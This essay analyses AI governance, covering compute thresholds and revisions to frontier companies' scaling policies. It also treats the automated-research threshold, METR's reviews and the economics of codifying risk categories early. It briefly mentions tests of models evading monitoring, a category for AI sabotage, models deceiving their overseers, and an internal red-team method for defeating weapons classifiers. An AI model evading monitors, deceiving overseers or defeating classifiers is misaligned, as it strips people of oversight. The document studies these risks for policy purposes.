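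When a compute threshold is used to decide which models to examine more closely, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than catching a harmless one. The dangerous model never gets the closer examination, while the harmless model's developer only has to send a notification and perhaps run some tests. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. SB 53 partly does this by requiring less of developers that cross the compute threshold but not the revenue one. According to the California State Assembly, these developers must still publish a high-level transparency report, but only large developers need a safety framework.

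A lower threshold would soon become outdated, though. Cutting California's threshold to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. Lawmakers could write a yearly reduction into the statute, but they would have to guess the rate in advance, and each cut would cover more models from universities and small companies.

Other measures also have problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities while o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital. A limit based on loss alone could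 therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Companies could also make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making a finished model look less capable is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan therefore wants to combine loss with tests of finished models, including tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and with a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies to check the results.

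Such tests fit the danger more closely, but a developer gets the results only after paying for the training, so they lack the predictability that compute was supposed to provide. AI companies have tried to manage this by setting capability thresholds in their own policies, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

Regulators could still use compute as an early measure if they counted all the compute a company uses for AI development in a year, not just the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. A company knows its yearly compute budget in advance, and an auditor could check it against the bills. The measure would miss a small company that copied published methods with little compute, so the regulator would still need the power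 to designate individual models, as the Commission can under Article 51.

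## How AI companies have rewritten their scaling policies

A company can work out a model's training compute from its bills, but to apply a capability threshold, it must find out what the model can do. Anthropic published the first scaling policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to the announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish such policies, but the companies still choose most of the content.

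AI companies can also change their scaling policies quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months, which is less time than the FDA took to answer one petition about hip implants.

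Such speed should suit learning-based governance, but each company has to follow the policy it writes. When a company changes a threshold, outsiders therefore have to work out whether it did so because it had found a better one or because it wanted one that was easier to meet.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its first policy on if-then commitments: if a model had a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and the stricter ASL-3 for more capable ones. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

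Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped to fill in the details once it knew more. At first it also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in groups that match the levels.

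Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) lists three original goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

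Anthropic ran into some practical problems in the first year. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. The policy also required a safety margin large enough that a model with six times the effective training would still be below the threshold, but Anthropic found that nobody could estimate such a margin with confidence.

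Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months. It also replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with, but the reasons were plausible, because a company learns little about its model from a hurried test.

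### The precautionary step in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it had lost confidence in its argument that its newest model couldn't help someone build a weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model could, but version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model under the weaker standard only if it could show that the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds.

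Karnofsky credits the policy with improving safety. To stop users from extracting weapons advice, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. These had to run inside the product without slowing it down or rejecting too many legitimate questions, which required help from busy teams across the company. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a very similar policy, but he is less sure that it justified all the effort.

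The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy in the month it activated ASL-3. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, whereas earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had expected protection even against technical colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

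The timing of that change is awkward because Anthropic narrowed a requirement just as it was about to apply, after two years in which it could have noticed the problem. But the activation was also burdensome, and the company could have avoided it by claiming more certainty about its model than it had.

### Why the thresholds were ambiguous

The if-then design assumed that tests could show when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic would then introduce the safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, a model could pass most of the quick biology tests, so there was no strong argument that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the model could help a real person in a laboratory, so the case for high risk was also weak.

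Anthropic tried to settle the matter by supporting an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that by the time they finish, the company has stronger models than those the participants used. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, more than nine months after the activation, that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

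He calls the space between the two arguments a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A cautious company in this zone can add safeguards to its own models, as Anthropic did. It is much harder to persuade a competitor or a legislature to accept the same burdens based on an inconclusive trial.

### Version 3.0 and the dropped pause commitment

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, the company said it rewrote the policy partly because the thresholds were ambiguous and the political climate was opposed to regulation. It also argued that one company could not meet the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

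The policy's introduction also argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

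Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied commitment to pause | No general commitment to pause |
| Future safeguards | Levels specified for two steps ahead | Only the next step |
| Protection against theft by states | A future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
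| Radiological and nuclear risks | Included | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Added |
| Overall assessment of risk | None required | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also made two commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is the only company with, or close to, a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither commitment requires a delay in the situation Anthropic considers likely, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

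Anthropic's old commitment to pause was less firm than many people thought. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. Karnofsky also holds the company responsible for that impression.

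Anthropic has partly replaced its pause commitment with two new documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. Risk Reports explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and cover some models it uses only internally.

The roadmap's early record is fairly good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for defeating the company's biological weapons classifiers. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal, almost three months early. But the company chose a target it thought it could reach, and it judged the result itself.

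### One threshold from 2024 to 2026

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. If AI can do much of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities could develop faster than anyone can test for them or build safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The nearest equivalent was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. It kept the old threshold only as a prompt for further tests and added one for advancing AI development.

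| Date | What the threshold required |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold (AI R&D-4): full automation of an entry-level, remote researcher's work. Higher threshold (AI R&D-5): a dramatic acceleration in AI development |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, clarified to mean progress in capabilities rather than researchers' productivity |
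| July 2026 | Replacement of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI and likely to lead to further acceleration |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models instead of relying on the threshold, and it published one that day. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy removed AI R&D-4 and the requirement attached to it.

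The February wording left it unclear what had to double. Version 3.4 clarifies this with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that makes that gain in one year has doubled the rate of progress.

This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing still grows threefold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for an overall gain of 81-fold. At the normal rate of threefold a year, that is three years of algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress. In this model, tripling the pace without more computing for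 experiments takes nine times as much labour. By the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by about 40% and overall progress by about 20%.

Anthropic described the April change mainly as a clarification, and the original phrase about compressing two years of progress fits the stricter meaning better. But a reader who took the other meaning could have expected the threshold to apply far sooner.

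The July change excluded cases where AI assistance only offsets a slowdown in AI progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI assistance, and the assistance kept it steady, AI would have doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold was supposed to capture the start of a self-reinforcing process, an idea it acknowledged had "proven difficult to operationalize".

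### METR's assessment of the AI research threshold

METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own findings. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the models, but METR found problems with the number of respondents and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* nevertheless agrees that the risk was very low at the time.

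By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga (2026). Models had begun to score too well on the company's most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already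 crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR published a broader study on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

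Applying these rates to the policy's example shows how much the uncertainty matters. In the table, each equal rise in the index is assumed to multiply effective scale by the same factor.

| Rate compared with the baseline | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal year) | 9-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 27-fold |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 65-fold |
| 1.97 (indicator in the August report) | 76-fold |
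| 2 (threshold) | 81-fold |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 470-fold |

The data are too uncertain to show whether progress has accelerated by more or less than a factor of two. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of only 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The policy also requires the new pace to be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that pace may differ from the one in METR's baseline period.

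The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR guessed that about 80% of it came from AI rather than from factors such as more staff or computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the published findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

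### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

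The July wording allowed for this, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores appear only after the research behind them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will introduce its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and the filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected, or when.

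In a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before that filing, Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about the company's progress. But the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company's overall progress crosses the threshold but no particular model does.

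The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take for the threshold itself, including recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The stronger measures, such as security that could withstand attempts by leading states to steal a model, are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

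### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, scored models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; autonomy; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if every score was medium or below with safeguards in place.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other measures, including its rules on political campaigning. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research and made AI self-improvement a tracked category. Under the new criteria, a tracked danger must be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria fit a biological weapon better than a gradual change in public opinion.

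Google DeepMind added risks to its framework, whereas OpenAI removed one. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025 it added an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them, and in September 2025 it added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two categories are not identical, but both concern AI that changes what people believe or do. That two leading companies reached opposite conclusions so close together suggests that new evidence was not the only reason for the revisions.

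The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also reduced the scale to two levels, high and critical. A model rated high needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated critical also needs them during development. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Like Anthropic, the company soon had to classify a model whose risk level was unclear. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

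In 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that its own tests supported the rating. This shows that OpenAI does not always avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. But under the 2025 rules, OpenAI can still release a model rated "Critical" if it considers its safeguards sufficient, so the rating restricts the company less than an automatic ban would.

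OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google warned in its framework the same year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had some way to relax their commitments because of competitors before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

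### Learning or retreat

Karnofsky defends version 3.0 as a correction of design mistakes. He always regarded the first policy as a draft, and he wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not hard to change all policies". He argues that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out not to improve safety. Staff may then satisfy the letter of a requirement while ignoring its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general.

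Many of Anthropic's smaller revisions fit this account. The company found that it couldn't estimate the safety margin, so it stopped requiring a precise one. It also replaced outdated tests. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and, from April 2026, letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews.

In its larger revisions, Anthropic has mostly strengthened the duties to publish information and weakened those that could delay a model. Karnofsky writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's business to a similar degree. Anthropic removed the requirement before it could apply.

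Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* call this a broken promise. One recalls many conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment that the public should hold the company to. Another argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then commitments that were the main reason to support the policy. Karnofsky replies that new kinds of projects often change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

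The two readings overlap, because one of the things Anthropic learned was how much it would lose by keeping its commitment. The disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would have made the world safer. Dropping the commitment was a sensible correction if a pause would only have let careless competitors take the lead. But Williams and Freund think a pause might have alarmed governments into acting, in which case Anthropic gave up the policy's most powerful effect just before it might have been needed. Karnofsky expects a pause in the grey zone would have looked like a false alarm. No company has tested either prediction by stopping development on its own for years.

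A stronger argument for the rewrite is that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered enormous expense or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky, who works at the company, confirms that risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". The incentive was more dangerous because the tests were ambiguous, so a company unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold could say it had not without lying.

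Later events are consistent with this argument. Less than nine months after Anthropic made crossing the AI research threshold less burdensome, it declared the threshold met, based on forecasts rather than proof. But there are other explanations. Its models had improved, METR had just published an estimate close to two, and a company that misleads investors in a share offering can face lawsuits. In the August report, Anthropic told the public "less than two" while its private estimate was nearly two, which suggests that lower stakes had not removed all the pressure.

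If crossing a threshold requires a company only to produce reports and plans, the company has little reason to hide that it has crossed the threshold, but the public also gets less protection. Outside review could ease this conflict, because the requirements could be stricter if someone other than the company decided whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's study was a step in that direction, although METR could not publish most of its best evidence and has no power to require anything.

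In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to apply their thresholds loosely. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he predicts they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically stays below the threshold, he expects them to act anyway. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a commitment is worth little if the company that made it can make exceptions.

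Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They think an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it would not keep, and they consider the Risk Reports a real improvement. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure, and they complain that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

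Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

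Anthropic was willing to pause in this case. Since April, its policy had explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thought best. The decision is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its old commitment because it would never accept a delay. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company chooses, and the policy sets no threshold that would let a competitor or a government predict when the next one will begin.

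## When early categories lock in errors

An AI company that regrets a threshold can rewrite it within weeks, but the FDA took 22 years to require approval for hip implants it had already made a high priority. Fixing a category early is much riskier for a government that corrects itself that slowly. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about land, factories and pollution. In their models, the best time to act depends largely on which mistakes people can undo.

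### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's foundational paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considers decisions such as whether to develop land when nobody knows how much later generations will value it in its natural state. An owner who waits can still build later but can't restore the original landscape after building. Waiting therefore has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open until people know more.

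Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory now gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, so it should build only if it expects the factory to do more than cover its cost. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) compares the two concepts. Both measure how uncertainty and irreversibility together change the value of preserving an ecosystem or postponing an investment.

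A legislature that puts AI companions in a high-risk category this year is in a similar position to the factory owner. It gives up the chance to see who is harmed before deciding, and companies spend money on compliance that they can't get back if the category turns out to be wrong.

But harm during the wait may also be irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects. A power station can't recover the money it spent on filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait, but acting now could prevent permanent damage to a forest if the pollution turns out to be harmful. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

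Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which the two effects almost cancel out. A government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton is expected to do $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment, and 2% of the pollution disappears each year. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage is actually $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy's expected benefits are worth $2.5 billion today, so under an ordinary analysis the government should act at once.

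If the government waits, it has a 50% chance of never needing to spend the money. In present value, waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in pollution damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year, the damage lasts longer and acting at once is better by $162 million.

Pindyck also considers a policy that the government can reverse after ten years, recovering part of the cost. With his original figures, acting at once is better than waiting if the government can recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. A policy that is easy to undo can therefore be worth adopting before anyone knows whether it is needed.

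Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the true damage will be either $0 or $40 a ton, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million. The government gains from waiting only if the damage turns out to be $0, because it then avoids paying for a policy it didn't need. If the damage is $40, it adopts the policy anyway. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak argument for early codification, and supporters need to show that the expected harm is large or hard to reverse. But Pindyck assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution, which leaves out the sudden catastrophes that worry Bengio.

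In Pindyck's 1998 model, information keeps arriving but never removes the uncertainty. The government should act once the damage reaches the level that an ordinary analysis requires, multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ gets smaller as future damage becomes harder to predict. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend and annual volatility of 20%, γ equals 2, so the government should wait until the damage reaches twice the ordinary level. This rule assumes that nobody can recover any of the policy's cost.

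The economist Charles Sims gives sunk costs and political inflexibility as reasons to adopt weaker environmental policies. He notes that together they often outweigh the case for caution based on irreversible damage, and he examines whether this still holds when pollution can pass a tipping point. For risk categories, political inflexibility may matter more than sunk costs, since a legislature can fail to repeal even a rule that costs little.

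A government gains nothing by waiting if the missing information can't become available, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy.

### A six-period model

An invented example combines these effects. Lawmakers have to classify a new kind of AI product, and they count the costs over the next six periods. A category chosen now has a 40% chance of being wrong. A wrong category costs €12 million per period, either because people are harmed or because companies have to meet useless requirements. After the first period, lawmakers either correct a wrong category, which costs €4 million, or leave it in place for good. If they instead wait one period before choosing, the lack of a category costs €10 million.

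If correction is certain, a wrong category costs €12 million for the first period and €4 million to fix, or €16 million in total. The category is wrong 40% of the time, so early codification costs €6.4 million on average. That is less than the €10 million cost of waiting, even if lawmakers always learn the right category by waiting.

Now suppose a wrong category has only a 20% chance of being corrected. It costs €12 million in the first period, then either €4 million to correct or €60 million over the remaining five periods if it stays in place. The average cost of early codification rises to 0.4 × (12 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 60), or €24.3 million, so waiting is better if it reveals the right category.

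Lawmakers may not learn from waiting, though. Suppose they learn only 25% of the time and otherwise face the same 40% risk of error. Waiting costs €10 million, and a mistake made afterward, with five periods left, costs an average of €51.2 million. The expected cost of waiting is then 10 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 51.2, or €25.4 million, which is again more than the expected cost of early codification.

| Chance of correction | Choose now | Wait, always learn | Wait, learn half the time | Wait, learn a quarter of the time |
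|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €6.4 million | €10 million | €13.2 million | €14.8 million |
| 80% | €10.9 million | €10 million | €15.0 million | €17.4 million |
| 50% | €17.6 million | €10 million | €17.6 million | €21.4 million |
| 20% | €24.3 million | €10 million | €20.2 million | €25.4 million |
| 0% | €28.8 million | €10 million | €22.0 million | €28.0 million |

If waiting always reveals the right category, early codification is better only when the chance of correcting a wrong category is above about 84%. When that chance is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if it reveals the right category at least 30% of the time. If waiting reveals nothing, early codification is better whatever the chance of correction, as the OECD's condition implies.

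The results also change if the harm done while waiting persists. Suppose one period without a category leaves injuries that cost another €3 million in each of the next five periods. Waiting then costs €25 million even if it always reveals the right category, slightly more than the €24.3 million for choosing now with a 20% chance of correction. Repeated delay has a similar effect, because three periods of waiting would cost €30 million.

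In the model, lawmakers have only one chance to correct a mistake. If they had a 20% chance to correct it after every period, early codification would cost €18.8 million instead of €24.3 million. The model also treats all errors as equally expensive, although a category that is too lax may do more harm, or less, than one that is too strict. It leaves out cases where lawmakers replace a correct category with a wrong one, perhaps under pressure from lobbyists. And it assumes that only waiting produces evidence, whereas lawmakers could learn more from an early category with reporting duties than from waiting without any.

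Nobody can measure the 40% risk of error for a real category, so the totals are less useful than the comparison between them. The chance of correction makes a large difference, and lawmakers can influence it when they write the rule.

### What makes a category hard to correct

#### Exemptions for existing products

A correction has little effect if the products that cause the harm are exempt from it. The European Union's 2026 amendment exempts models already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. US device law similarly shielded older products such as metal-on-metal hips.

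In the six-period model, suppose lawmakers always correct a wrong category after the first period, but half the products that cause the cost are exempt. The cost then falls to €6 million a period instead of zero. Early codification costs an average of 0.4 × (12 + 4 + 30), or €18.4 million, almost three times as much as when the correction covers every product.

An exemption can also make a correction easier to pass, because companies that can keep selling their products have less reason to oppose it. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, since companies can sell more products in the meantime and then ask for those to be exempt. The EU postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, which gave sellers of CV tools that much longer to get a version onto the market. The new ban on AI-generated intimate images leaves less room for this because it covers using an app that makes them, not just selling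 one, so it also applies to people who already have the app.

#### Comparing new risks with old ones

The Article 7 test compares new uses with those already in Annex III, so a mistake in the original list also affects later decisions. A list that contains only very dangerous uses makes a moderately dangerous one hard to add, while a mild use listed by mistake makes other mild uses easier to add.

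The European Commission rejected several suggestions on this basis in its first review, including certain systems for livestock farming and software that helps viewers find media services of public interest. It also left out cameras that measure crowd density, because they help keep people safe without directly affecting their rights, unlike the law enforcement uses on the list. These decisions seem reasonable, and the review doesn't show that the test has so far kept out any use that belonged on the list.

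When deciding whether to recommend a new ban, the Commission considers whether a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and whether other EU laws leave a gap, without making any such comparison. The ban on intimate images passed in 2026 even though bans require legislation, whereas the Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own. Public anger over those images probably mattered more than the wording of either test, so this contrast is only weak evidence that the comparison causes lock-in.

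#### Money already spent on compliance

Money that companies have spent on complying with a mistaken category and can't recover is not in itself a good reason to keep the category, because it is gone whatever lawmakers do. But having spent it can give those companies a reason to defend the category. Rogers's data on medical devices are consistent with this motive, but they don't show that established companies tried to stop the FDA from moving devices to a lower class.

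Companies in the cases covered here mostly wanted lighter categories. VDMA, the German machinery association, came closest to defending the existing rules when it preferred the original text to a halfway solution.

Lawmakers have also changed at least one AI Act duty after companies had begun to comply with it. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendment requires them only to support staff in developing that knowledge, because lawmakers thought the original duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Firms that had already bought training courses didn't prevent the change, but they probably lost little by it, and a company that had spent €600,000 on high-risk compliance might oppose changes to those rules more strongly.

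Changing a category can also force companies to spend more, but this affects the model's result less than resistance does. If the cost of correction triples from €4 million to €12 million and correction is still certain, early codification costs €9.6 million, slightly less than waiting. If companies cite that expense to block the correction, early codification can cost as much as €28.8 million.

#### Standards and certifiers

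Technical standards can tie a category to other rules. The planned standards for AI in regulated products should build on the general AI Act standards, so if a general standard contains a mistake, engineers may have to correct it in several places.

The amendment also introduces codes for the types of AI that each certifier may assess. Some codes cover products under Annex I, some cover biometric systems under Annex III, and others cover the underlying technology. If the EU later decided that CV tools needed outside assessment, it would probably have to add a code, and certifiers would have to show they could competently assess hiring software. The Commission can change the codes by delegated act, so adding one need not take long, but finding qualified assessors might take a while.

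Manufacturers can still use AI Act standards after the machinery change, which is evidence that standards don't always prevent a category from being changed. A standard that works under more than one category can make a correction easier, because companies don't have to start over.

#### Copying by other governments

When one government copies another's category, as New York partly did with California's rules for frontier developers, each has a reason not to change its version alone. If California lowers its compute threshold to cover more efficient models, companies could face different definitions in the two states until New York does the same.

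Copying is a plausible cause of lock-in, but it did not block a correction in any of the cases covered here. Different rules across jurisdictions don't guarantee a quick correction. For example, Europe acted first on artificial hips, but this did not prompt the United States to act soon afterwards.

### How quickly AI changes between reviews

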